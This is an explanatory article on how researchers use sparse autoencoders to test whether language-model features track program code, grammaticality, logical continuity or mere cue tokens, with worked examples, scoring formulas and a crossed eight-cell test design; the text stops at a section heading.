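# What sparse features in language models track: code, grammaticality or logical continuity

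## Sparse features and the three explanations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to study a larger one, here a language model. It rewrites the model's internal numbers as a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any given point in a text. Some features take high values on code and other tightly structured writing, and it is often unclear what such a feature tracks. It may respond to code itself, to text that obeys the rules of its language (grammaticality), or to text in which each step follows from the one before (logical continuity). A simpler explanation is that it responds to a few words and symbols that are common in code.

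### From tokens to activation vectors

A language model takes in a text and puts out a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are the units into which the model's tokenizer cuts the text: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, line breaks. The model gives each token a vector, which is a list of *d* numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to each vector. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

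$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{FFN}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$, $\Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{MHA}}$ is the contribution of the attention sublayer, which draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, and $\Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{FFN}}$ is the contribution of the feed-forward sublayer, which works on each token separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model normalises the vector, multiplies it by a matrix that holds one row per token of the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. An activation vector is any such list of internal numbers at one token, whether it comes from the residual stream or from inside a sublayer.

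*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that attention at a given token reads from that token and all the tokens before it. The vector at a closing bracket can therefore carry information about the whole program up to that point, and a feature that is active on the bracket may have nothing to do with brackets. Because attention never reads later tokens, an error in line four of a program can't change any activation in line two.

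### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

An activation vector is hard to interpret one number at a time, because each number is the output of one neuron and most neurons don't stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who had looked only at the HTTP requests might have taken it for a code neuron. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic.

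Polysemanticity is usually explained by superposition, in which a network uses more directions than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues put forward the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where they trained small networks to fit five features into two dimensions and varied how rarely the features occurred. Superposition works when most features are absent from most texts, because two features with overlapping directions then seldom occur together and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, most potential collisions never happen. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports strong superposition in large language models as well.

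Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to several kinds of context. Bricken and colleagues calculate the loss for a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of context, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training a model to predict text can therefore favour neurons that mix contexts, even without superposition.

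### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE looks for the directions and ignores the neurons. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. In the form that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use for a large public set of SAEs, the two are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The symbols are:

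- $x$, an activation vector of *n* numbers from the language model;
- $f(x)$, a list of *M* numbers, with *M* much larger than *n*, whose entry $f_i$ is the activation of feature *i* at that token;
- $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, the encoder and decoder matrices, with $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ as constant offsets (biases);
- $\sigma$, a function that sets many entries to zero, in the simplest case ReLU, which replaces every negative number by zero;
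- $\hat{x}$, the SAE's reconstruction of $x$.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases so as to make a loss small on average over a great many activation vectors. The simplest version, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The feature directions must have a fixed length; otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the directions to match.

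As a toy example, let $x$ have two numbers and let the SAE have three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), used for both encoding and decoding, with all biases at zero. The first feature stands for city names, the second for dates and the third for Python keywords. At some keyword, $x$ = (−1.2, −1.6). The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction and gets −1.2, −0.56 and 2. ReLU turns these into $f$ = (0, 0, 2), and the decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, −0.8), which is exactly $x$. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. An equally strong date would give $x$ = (−1.2, 1.6) and $f$ = (0, 2, 0). The first neuron has the same value, −1.2, for the date and the keyword, but a different feature is active for each.

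The same toy model shows two ways in which feature values can mislead. Suppose a token is a city name at strength 1 and a keyword at strength 2, so that $x$ = (−0.2, −1.6). The encoder gives (0, 0, 1.4), so the city name feature is zero, the keyword feature is almost a third too low, and the squared error is 0.64. A feature at zero is therefore weak evidence that the property is absent. The L1 penalty also pulls values down even without a collision. In the first example, an activation of 1.95 gives a loss of 0.1975, slightly lower than the loss at the correct value of 2. Partly for this reason, newer SAEs use other rules. TopK SAEs keep the *K* largest entries and zero the rest. The JumpReLU SAEs of McDougall and colleagues zero every entry below a learned threshold, and their loss penalizes the number of active features (an L0 penalty), regardless of their size.

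Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that the features did not capture. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

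Researchers use the word "feature" both for what an SAE learns and for what a text contains. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses it in the second sense, so a feature's value depends only on the text and the feature could exist without any model. McDougall and colleagues call the learned entries "latents" to keep the two apart. Here, "feature" always means the learned entry, and "property" means something a text has or lacks. Liu and Deng (2026) stress in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that each feature has two directions. The encoder direction reads from the activations and determines whether the feature fires, and the decoder direction writes back when it does. These two directions can have different meanings.

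Transcoders and crosscoders, two relatives of the SAE, also produce sparse features. Transcoders predict a sublayer's output from its input, while crosscoders reconstruct the activations of several layers or models at once. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats all three as cases of one method. The same questions about meaning apply to the features of all three.

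### One function, four explanations

Consider a feature that fires throughout the following Python function.

```python
def mean(values):
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        total = total + v
    return total / len(values)
```

The function is code, it obeys Python's grammar, and it is full of brackets, colons and keywords. Its lines also follow from one another, since the loop adds to a total that the second line set up and the last line divides the result. A thousand more functions like it would not show which of these properties the feature tracks. Templeton and colleagues require an interpretation to be specific, meaning that the concept should reliably be present when the feature is active. Ordinary working code has all four properties, so all four interpretations pass. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 SAE studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov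 and colleagues (2026) rate a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. They treat a feature description as a hypothesis that must separate the intended property from the alternatives. That requires stating each explanation so that it could turn out false.

According to the code explanation, the feature fires because the text is program code, valid or not. Deleting a colon from a Python program should therefore leave the feature active, since the text is still recognisably Python. The explanation is wrong if small syntax errors switch the feature off, or if the feature is as active on well-edited prose as on programs.

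According to the grammaticality explanation, the feature tracks whether text follows the formal rules of its language, in both prose and code. The feature could fire on either well-formed text or violations. The explanation is false if the feature's value doesn't change when only well-formedness changes. If the value changes for Python but not for English, the feature may still track Python syntax, but that is a narrower claim and should be named separately.

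The continuity explanation holds that the feature tracks how a step relates to what came before it, so a line in isolation has no continuity. Suppose someone fills the function's body with `total = 0`, `colour = "red"` and `return 7`. Each line is valid Python and the whole function runs, but no line leads to another. If the feature behaves the same on this version as on the original, it does not track continuity.

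The cue-token explanation says that the feature fires on particular tokens, regardless of the kind of text they appear in. This could be true of any SAE feature. Cunningham and colleagues found features that activate only on apostrophes, only on full stops, only on the word "the" and only on line breaks. Liu and Deng compared feature directions with the model's vocabulary and found that about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models (24.0% and 25.6%) push the output towards a coherent cluster of tokens, though the share depends on cut-offs that they set by inspection. The explanation is false if the feature stays off when the same tokens appear in a shopping list or a railway timetable, or stays on in a program without them. Anyone defending it has to name the tokens beforehand, because some list of tokens will fit any finite set of examples. Context complicates the test, because one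 of the apostrophe features doesn't fire on many apostrophes, and other features fire on those in "we'll" and in "don't".

### Grammaticality, acceptability, plausibility and string probability

Grammaticality is the easiest of these properties to confuse with related ones. A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of its language, and plausible if what it describes could well happen. Its acceptability is how natural it sounds to speakers, and Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) note in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that these judgments vary with both grammar and plausibility. String probability is the probability a model assigns to the whole text. The linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, absurd and, at least when he coined it, very improbable. Code can also be correct but improbable. Hardly any programs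 open with `import numpy as zebra`, but it is as valid in Python as the very common `import numpy as np`.

Hu and colleagues write the probability of a string *s* as

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

where *m* is the message that a speaker wants to convey and *g* is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 if an error slips in. Errors are rare, so a string with an error in it loses probability. But rare messages lose probability too, and the second loss can be the larger one. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical, and "He went to the store herself" is not, yet the second is close to a much more common message. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in fact gave a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because texts written on Earth tend to mention one moon. It follows that no single cut-off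 on probability will sort grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in general. Probability becomes informative within a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the property under test, since there the message is nearly constant.

A feature that simply rises with string probability would look like a grammaticality feature on many tests and like a continuity feature on many others. To test whether models represent grammar separately from probability, researchers have mostly used linear probes, which are classifiers that read a property off a single direction in the full activations, without an SAE. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from news and books, damaged copies of them by inserting, deleting or shuffling tokens, and trained a probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies. The probe did better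 than string probability on benchmarks of human grammar judgments. It did worse than string probability on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility, as a direction that tracks grammar should. Its scores correlated only weakly with string probability. On Dutch minimal pairs, string probability did better than the probe in all four models tested, as one would expect from the argument of Hu and colleagues.

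Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested whether their grammaticality probe was tracking probability instead, using 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The probe is the average activation vector of the grammatical sentences minus that of the ungrammatical ones. In one condition, they built it from grammatical sentences in the least probable fifth of their material and ungrammatical sentences in the most probable fifth. A probe that tracked probability should then have become much less accurate, but the largest drop in accuracy in any model was 3.19 percentage points.

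These results concern natural language and the whole activation vector. They make it reasonable to think that a grammaticality direction exists for an SAE to find, but they do not establish that any particular SAE has found it, let alone that the direction extends to Python.

### A program that parses, runs, or does what the user asked

Code can be correct on at least three levels, and small edits to the function above distinguish them. The table shows the result of calling each version on [2, 4, 9], whose mean is 5.

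| Edit | Parses | Runs | Returns the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | yes | yes | yes |
| Delete the colon after `def mean(values)` | no | no | no |
| Misspell `total` as `totl` in the last line | yes | no | no |
| Shorten the last line to `return total` | yes | yes | no |

Only the first level, parsing, is grammaticality in the strict sense. Python parses the misspelt name and raises an error when the line runs, but many compiled languages would reject it earlier, so the boundary between the levels depends to some extent on the language. Whether the code runs also depends on the input, since even the unedited function divides by zero on an empty list. The last level depends on what the user requested. `return total` is wrong in a function that should give the mean but right in one that should give the sum, so a feature could track this level only if something earlier in the text, such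 as the function's name, makes clear what the user wanted.

The misspelt name is a poor test item by itself because a feature that reacts to it might be tracking failure at run time, continuity or string probability. The program still parses but no longer runs, the last line refers to something no earlier line set up, and `totl` is an improbable token there. Templeton and colleagues list errors in code among the more abstract concepts for which they found features, but a label like that doesn't specify the level of error.

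### Features that mix properties

A single explanation may not fully account for a feature. One of the first five features that Cunningham and colleagues list from one of their SAEs fires, according to its automatically generated description, on the number 5 and, at low to moderate levels, on personal names. Related properties can also mix. When Li and Kim built probes from one grammatical contrast and tested them on grammar datasets, 55.9% of the trials succeeded. When they tested grammar probes on sentences that differed in plausibility, truth or vividness, 11.2% succeeded. They conclude that their grammaticality direction combines grammar and general acceptability, with grammar as the larger part.

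A code feature might be a composite in the same way. Suppose it averages 5 on valid Python, 3 on Python with syntax errors and 0 on prose of any kind. Being code then accounts for most of its activation and being well-formed for the rest. Answering only yes or no to either explanation would misdescribe the feature, because the size of each effect matters as much as its presence. A more specialised feature can also take over some of the cases that a broader one would otherwise cover, which researchers call absorption, so a gap in a feature's activity may reflect how the SAE split the cases among its features.

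## Finding features that respond to code

The usual way to look for a code feature is to run programs and prose through a language model and see which SAE features are more active on the programs. These are candidate features, because nobody has yet tested what they mean, and which ones appear depends on the texts chosen. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) distinguishes this contrastive method from a second one, in which a language model writes a short description of every feature and the researcher searches the descriptions. The results of that search depend on the examples used to write each description.

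### Choosing a model, a layer and an SAE

Few researchers need to train their own SAE. Gemma Scope 2, the set from McDougall and colleagues, covers all layers and sublayers of Google's Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with TopK SAEs that keep 50 or 100 features per token out of roughly 32,000 to 128,000. The Qwen Team trained these SAEs on the base version of six of the models and on the instruction-tuned version of the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B. Researchers should run their texts through the version the SAE was trained on, since its reconstructions may be worse on the other.

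The layer limits what a feature can respond to. Before the first attention sublayer, a token's vector contains nothing about earlier tokens, so no feature there can track continuity. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each of six models for features that fire on grammatical errors. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B for features that separate programming problems the model solves from those it fails. A wider search is more likely to include the right feature, but it also raises the chance that some feature scores high by luck.

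### From one value per token to one value per text

An SAE gives each feature a value at every token, but comparing texts usually requires one value per text. Researchers use the maximum over the tokens, the mean, or the value at the last token. Suppose a feature has the value 8 on one token of a ten-token text and 0 on the other nine, so its maximum is 8 and its mean is 0.8. On another text it has the value 2 on all ten tokens, so its maximum and mean are both 2. The first text has the higher maximum, but the second has the higher mean. A feature for a particular keyword would produce the first pattern, and a feature for code in general would be closer to the second, so the values for individual tokens are worth keeping even after they have been combined into one.

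The maximum also grows with the length of the text. If a feature fires at random on one token in a thousand in any text, it will fire at least once in about 39% of 500-token programs but in only about 10% of 100-token paragraphs, so it would look like a code feature merely because the programs were longer. Cutting all texts to the same number of tokens removes this error. Activation vectors at the first token can also be extremely large. The Qwen Team found such outliers mostly in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B and left them out of SAE training, so a feature's value at that token may mean little.

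The last token can carry a summary of the text because attention gives it access to all earlier tokens. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a test of automatic feature descriptions across languages, scripts and rewordings, compared the last token with the mean over all tokens on Gemma 3 27B. The experimental conditions had the same order with both methods, but only the last token separated them cleanly from their baselines. Programs often end in a bracket and paragraphs in a full stop, so a feature for closing brackets could rank first in a search for code features. Ending every text with the same token makes this less likely, although the token before it will still differ.

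Tahimic and Cheng took their feature values at the last token of the prompt, which contains a problem description, three test cases and the comment "# Solution:". The labels "correct" and "incorrect" refer to the program that the model writes afterwards, so a feature that predicts the label can't be reacting to an error in that program. It could be reacting to how hard the problem is.

### Four scores and what they measure

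Let *A* be the set of texts with the property and *B* the set without it. Cohen's *d*, a standard statistic, divides the difference between the two means by the typical spread within a set. For sets of equal size,

$$d = \frac{\bar a_A - \bar a_B}{\sqrt{(s_A^2 + s_B^2)/2}}$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean value of the feature over all the texts in a set, including the zeros, and $s$ is the standard deviation. Multiplying all of a feature's values by ten leaves *d* unchanged. A feature gets a high *d* by firing on more texts in *A*, by firing more strongly on them, or both.

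Tahimic and Cheng's *t*-statistic leaves out the zeros:

$$t = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2/N_A + \sigma_B^2/N_B}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the non-zero activations only, and $N$ is the total number of texts in the set. The score measures whether the feature fires more strongly on *A* when it fires. The denominator uses the number of all texts rather than the number of non-zero activations, so it understates the uncertainty in the means. If a feature fires on a quarter of the texts in each set, *t* is twice as large as it would be with the right count. Features that fire on only a few texts can therefore rank too high.

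For the separation score, only whether a feature fires matters:

$$\mathrm{sep} = f_A - f_B$$

where $f$ is the share of texts in a set on which the feature is above zero. A score of 1 means that it fires on every text in *A* and on none in *B*. Tahimic and Cheng compute it at the last prompt token. The Qwen Team uses the same difference to find features for toxic language, but counts a feature as firing if it is above zero anywhere in the text. The strength of the activation makes no difference, so a value of 0.01 counts as much as a value of 50.

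Hardy and Padó's sensitivity score works on minimal pairs. Theirs come from BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs that differ in one word, with one sentence grammatical and the other not:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|D|\,T}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\left(a^{\mathrm{bad}}_{i,t} - a^{\mathrm{good}}_{i,t}\right)$$

The sum runs over the pairs $i$ and the tokens $t$, with $|D|$ the number of pairs and $T$ the number of tokens in a sentence. $\Phi$ is the average amount by which the feature is more active on the bad sentence. Tokens before the point where the sentences diverge add zero, since the model's input is identical up to there. A feature that fires only on the error gets a low score in long sentences. For example, a difference of 5 on one token out of ten contributes 0.5. Because the formula does not divide by the spread, features with large values tend to score higher than features with small ones.

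In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fit a one-variable logistic classifier to each feature and keep the feature that predicts the label with the lowest error. The classifier's input is the feature's value before the encoder sets small entries to zero, so a feature that would be off on most of the texts can still be chosen.

### Two features, two rankings

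Suppose a researcher has 100 programs and 100 prose texts of equal length, and each feature has one value per text. Feature P fires on 90 of the programs and 10 of the prose texts. In both sets, half of its non-zero values are 1 and half are 3. Feature Q fires on 60 programs and 60 prose texts. Half of its non-zero values are 10 and half are 14 in the programs, while half are 6 and half are 10 in the prose.

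| Score | Feature P | Feature Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's *d* | 1.7 | 0.46 |
| *t* on non-zero activations | 0 | 14.1 |
| Separation score | 0.8 | 0 |
| Plain difference in means | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The plain difference in means replaces the sensitivity score, which has the same form but needs paired examples. P ranks first by Cohen's *d* and the separation score, and Q ranks first by the other two measures. P fits the code explanation better because it is mostly on for programs and off for prose. Q is on equally often in both sets and might track something that varies by degree, such as how predictable the text is. A feature like Q might still suit someone who wants to measure how severe an error is.

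The two measures also rank different features highest in real data. In layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, Tahimic and Cheng found that feature 14439 had the highest *t* for correct solutions and feature 11225 had the highest separation score. They chose the *t*-statistic to find features that predict errors and the separation score to find features for steering. The best separation score was only 0.221, meaning that the feature fired on 22 percentage points more of the prompts that led to correct solutions than of those that led to incorrect ones.

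### Luck and features that fire everywhere

With so many features, some will score well by chance. If no feature differed between the sets and every score were an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the highest of 16,384 scores would be about 4 on average. Across 26 layers of that size, it would be about 4.7. Tahimic and Cheng's two highest *t* values were 5.1 and 5.7. The comparison is rough, because they had already removed some features and their formula inflates *t*, but it shows why a high score on the selection texts is not enough to establish that a feature differs between the sets. They chose features on half of their problems and kept 40% for the later analysis, so that a feature that had scored well only by chance would do worse there.

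They had removed features active on more than 2% of a general text sample called pile-10k. This filter removes features that respond to nearly all language and differ only slightly between the two sets. In a search for code features, though, it might also remove a feature that is active on every token of every program, because the Pile, the collection behind the sample, contains a good deal of program code. It is safer to measure how often a feature is active on prose alone.

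### Specificity and sensitivity

A ranking gives the order of the features but not how reliable the top one is. In their 2023 study of a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues checked two things separately. A feature has high specificity if the property is usually present when the feature is active, and high sensitivity if the feature is usually active when the property is present. Other fields call these precision and recall. (Sensitivity in this sense has nothing to do with Hardy and Padó's sensitivity score.)

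A feature's specificity depends on how common the property is in the texts being tested. Feature P fires on 90 of 100 programs and 10 of 100 prose texts, so its specificity is 90% when the two sets are the same size. If only one text in a hundred were a program, P would fire on about 11 prose texts for every program it fired on, and its specificity would be about 8%. Balanced sets therefore make a feature look more specific than it would be on ordinary text.

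Checking specificity over millions of tokens requires some automatic way to tell whether the property is present. Bricken and colleagues used a likelihood ratio,

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

where $s$ is a short string, the numerator is its probability in the context that the feature supposedly tracks, and the denominator is its probability in the training data as a whole. For DNA sequences, they modelled the context as random strings of the letters A, T, C and G. A given string of six letters then has a probability of 1 in 4,096. If its probability in the data as a whole is one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is about 12, and the string very probably comes from a DNA sequence. Some tokens, such as "CAT", also occur elsewhere, so they always scored at least two tokens together.

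One of their features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its value was above 5. Its sensitivity was lower. In a random sample, the feature missed five instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", and each time another Arabic-script feature fired instead. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activity and the likelihood ratio had a correlation of 0.74, which reflects both kinds of error.

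The automatic check can be wrong. The likelihood ratio for DNA missed sequences containing spaces or punctuation, and the feature fired on many of those, so some of the feature's apparent false positives were correct.

It is harder to check whether text is program code, because no fixed set of characters defines code. A parser would reject code with syntax errors, so a code feature that fired on it would wrongly seem to respond to things other than code. A statistical model of common code tokens would give high scores to text full of brackets and keywords, so a feature that only detects those tokens would wrongly seem to detect code. Labelling texts by their source, such as whether they come from a Python file, avoids both problems, but it would also count comments and long strings in the file as code.

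A cruder check is a regular expression, a pattern that matches certain strings, such as `def` followed by a name and a bracket. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) used such patterns to compare single neurons with entries in a codebook, an earlier kind of sparse representation. A detector that fires only on the clearest cases has high precision but low recall, so comparing precision alone would unfairly favour it. They therefore set each neuron's threshold so that its recall matched that of the codebook entry. In a model trained on number sequences with 100 known hidden states, the codebook entries reached an average precision of 97.1%, against 70.5% for the best neurons. Matching recall in this way also allows a fair comparison between a candidate code feature and a simple list of tokens. If the list is as precise as the feature at equal recall, the feature adds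 no evidence against the cue-token explanation.

### Automated descriptions

People can't read examples for tens of thousands of features, so researchers have language models describe them. A program collects texts on which a feature fires strongly, and a language model summarises what they have in common. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains, a scorer then uses the description to predict where the feature fires, and the description is scored by how well these predictions match the actual firing. By default, the benchmark does this for 1,000 randomly chosen features with a budget of two million tokens.

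How much a good score means depends on the negative examples, the texts on which the feature does not fire. Suppose a feature fires only on the first line of Python functions, and its description is "program code". Given ten function headers and ten news snippets, the scorer predicts all twenty correctly. If we replaced the news snippets with ten other lines from the same programs, it would get only the headers right and score 50%. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore grade the evidence for a description as moderate when it predicts activation on unseen positive and negative examples, and as stronger when the negatives are hard ones that resemble the positives.

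Gao and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier scoring method that relied too heavily on recall. One feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" received a high score. They expect this problem to get worse in larger SAEs, whose features are more specific. Measuring precision with a large language model took too much computation, so they tried a less demanding method that describes each feature by patterns of tokens. The method takes a text on which the feature fires and finds the shortest ending that keeps at least half of the activation. It then replaces each remaining token with a blank and records which ones matter.

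Shortening the context is a quick first test for a candidate code feature. If the single token `return` is enough to activate the feature, the cue-token explanation looks likely. If the feature needs the preceding twenty tokens, a list of single tokens can't fully explain its activation, although a longer fixed phrase still might.

A feature's description can wrongly suggest that it responds to program code. On Neuronpedia, a website with pages for individual SAE features, two OpenAI models described feature 7454 in an SAE for GPT-2 small as "programming code keywords and related terms" and "references to coding and programming within text". A search of descriptions for "programming" would therefore find it. But the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most are all forms of the word "code", such as "Code", "codes" and "coded". The SAE also reads the residual stream before the first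 layer, where no attention has yet taken place, so the feature can't distinguish "code" in a discussion of Python from "code" in "dress code".

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Most people who look up a feature first see its strongest examples, where it is most likely to seem specific to one kind of text, as the rise from 25% to 98% in the Arabic-script feature suggests. Reading examples from every level of activation gives a fairer picture. Reading programs on which the feature is zero also helps, since they may show that it covers only one programming language or one part of a line. High activations still deserve more weight because they generally have a larger effect on the model's output.

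A feature's top tokens may look closely related and still not establish what the feature detects. A feature whose top tokens include "vs", "differently", "compared", "greater" and "per" might detect those words wherever they occur, or it might detect comparisons. It might also serve some further purpose for which comparisons are only one input. To help separate the first two possibilities, we could check the feature's values on sentences like "Anna is the tallest of the three", which makes a comparison without any of the words, and "£5 per visit", which contains "per" but makes no comparison. More top examples probably would not help. The same question arises for code when the top tokens include "if", "return" and brackets.

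The examples also depend on the collection they come from. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an earlier language model, in which the apparent meaning of a unit changed with the corpus that supplied its top examples. More recently, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) examined a few features from SAEs for GPT-2 that broke a mathematical condition when the model read code. On code, between 60% and 100% of their activations fell on whitespace, so they looked like indentation features. On web text, most of the same features responded to formatting and to fragments of characters, such as pieces of the curly apostrophe in "don't", rows of equals signs and stray spaces. Someone who had only one of the two collections would have described them wrongly. These features were unusual, so we cannot tell from them how common the problem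 is, but checking a candidate on at least two collections takes little work.

### What a candidate feature establishes

A high score on held-out texts shows that a feature's activity differs between two sets of texts, under one way of combining the tokens, but not how the model uses the feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma 2 9B. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Setting the task's top-ranked feature to zero barely changed this probability, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. They chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it is an illustration and not a typical case.

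Guo and colleagues argue that ordinary texts show how a model responds only to the combinations of activations that occur in them. Two models could give the same outputs on all of those texts and still respond differently when a researcher pushes the activations in a new direction, so no score computed from the texts alone could tell them apart. Guo and colleagues then used four models to test predictions of what happens when a single feature is set to zero. Predictions from a linear fit between the feature and the output had the right sign in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions from the model's gradients. Part of this gap arose because the fit used only the last token, where many of the features never fire. The tasks were factual recall, word puzzles and arithmetic, so the numbers may differ for code. Guo and colleagues still consider scores computed from texts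 useful for finding candidate features.

A high score also doesn't establish which difference between the sets the feature tracks. Suppose the programs all come from well-tested projects and the prose comes from internet forum posts with typos and unfinished sentences. A feature that fits any of the four explanations could then fire on 90 of 100 programs and 10 of 100 posts, for a separation score of 0.8.

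## Building test texts that separate the explanations

Ordinary programs are code, well-formed, logically continuous and full of brackets, so testing a candidate feature requires texts in which these properties vary separately. A crossed design varies three of them independently. Each text is in Python or English, is well-formed or breaks one rule, and ends with a step that either follows from the rest or does not. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of text, or cells. Separating the effect of punctuation requires additional texts.

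The closest precedent is an experiment on people. *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations* (Kuo and Prat, 2024) varied form and meaning independently in lines of Python. After seeing the list `pets = ["dog", "cat", "hamster"]`, for example, a programmer might read `for animal in pets`, the implausible `for fruit in pets`, the invalid `for "animal" in pets`, or `for "fruit" in pets`, which is both implausible and invalid. Implausible names changed the brain's electrical response 300 to 500 milliseconds after the critical word. Syntax errors changed it at 500 to 800 milliseconds, when implausible names had no significant effect. The two responses would have been hard to tell apart if the experiment had compared only ordinary programs with broken ones.

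### The eight cells

In this sample item, the texts within each language differ only in the last step. Every Python text opens with `def total(prices, names):` and every English text opens with "The clerk has some prices and some names, and needs a total."

| Form | Last step | Python | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | Follows | `return sum(prices)` | Now she is adding the prices. |
| Well-formed | Does not follow | `return sorted(names)` | Now she is sorting the names. |
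| Rule broken | Follows | `return sum(prices]` | Now she are adding the prices. |
| Rule broken | Does not follow | `return sorted(names]` | Now she are sorting the names. |

The Python errors break the rule that a closing bracket must match the opening one, and the English errors break the rule that a verb must agree with its subject. Each error replaces one token with a similar one. The line `return sorted(names)` is valid and would run, but sorting names doesn't fit a function called `total`.

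Breaking only one rule matters because a broken text must still be recognizable as continuous or discontinuous, which requires the intended step to be clear. In the framework of Hu and colleagues, a string with a single error usually has an obvious intended message. They illustrate this with the eight strings that can be made from "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of the strings are grammatical and five are not, which gives 15 pairs, but only 7 of these pairs differ in only one word. "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerge" differ in all three words, so a feature that separates them could be responding to any of the changes.

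### What each explanation predicts

| Text | Code | Well-formedness | Violations | Continuity | Code punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, well-formed, follows | high | high | low | high | high |
| Python, well-formed, does not follow | high | high | low | low | high |
| Python, rule broken, follows | high | low | high | high | high |
| Python, rule broken, does not follow | high | low | high | low | high |
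| English, well-formed, follows | low | high | low | high | low |
| English, well-formed, does not follow | low | high | low | low | low |
| English, rule broken, follows | low | low | high | high | low |
| English, rule broken, does not follow | low | low | high | low | low |

A search for features that fire more on well-formed text would miss one that fires on violations, but Hardy and Padó's sensitivity score would rank it near the top. A feature could also fire where continuity breaks, in which case the continuity column would be reversed.

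String probability has no column because its predictions are graded. Within each language, it would usually be highest when the text is well-formed and the last step follows, and lowest when neither is true.

The columns for code and punctuation are identical. However many texts we collect for the eight cells, they cannot decide between these two explanations.

### Breaking continuity without breaking the code

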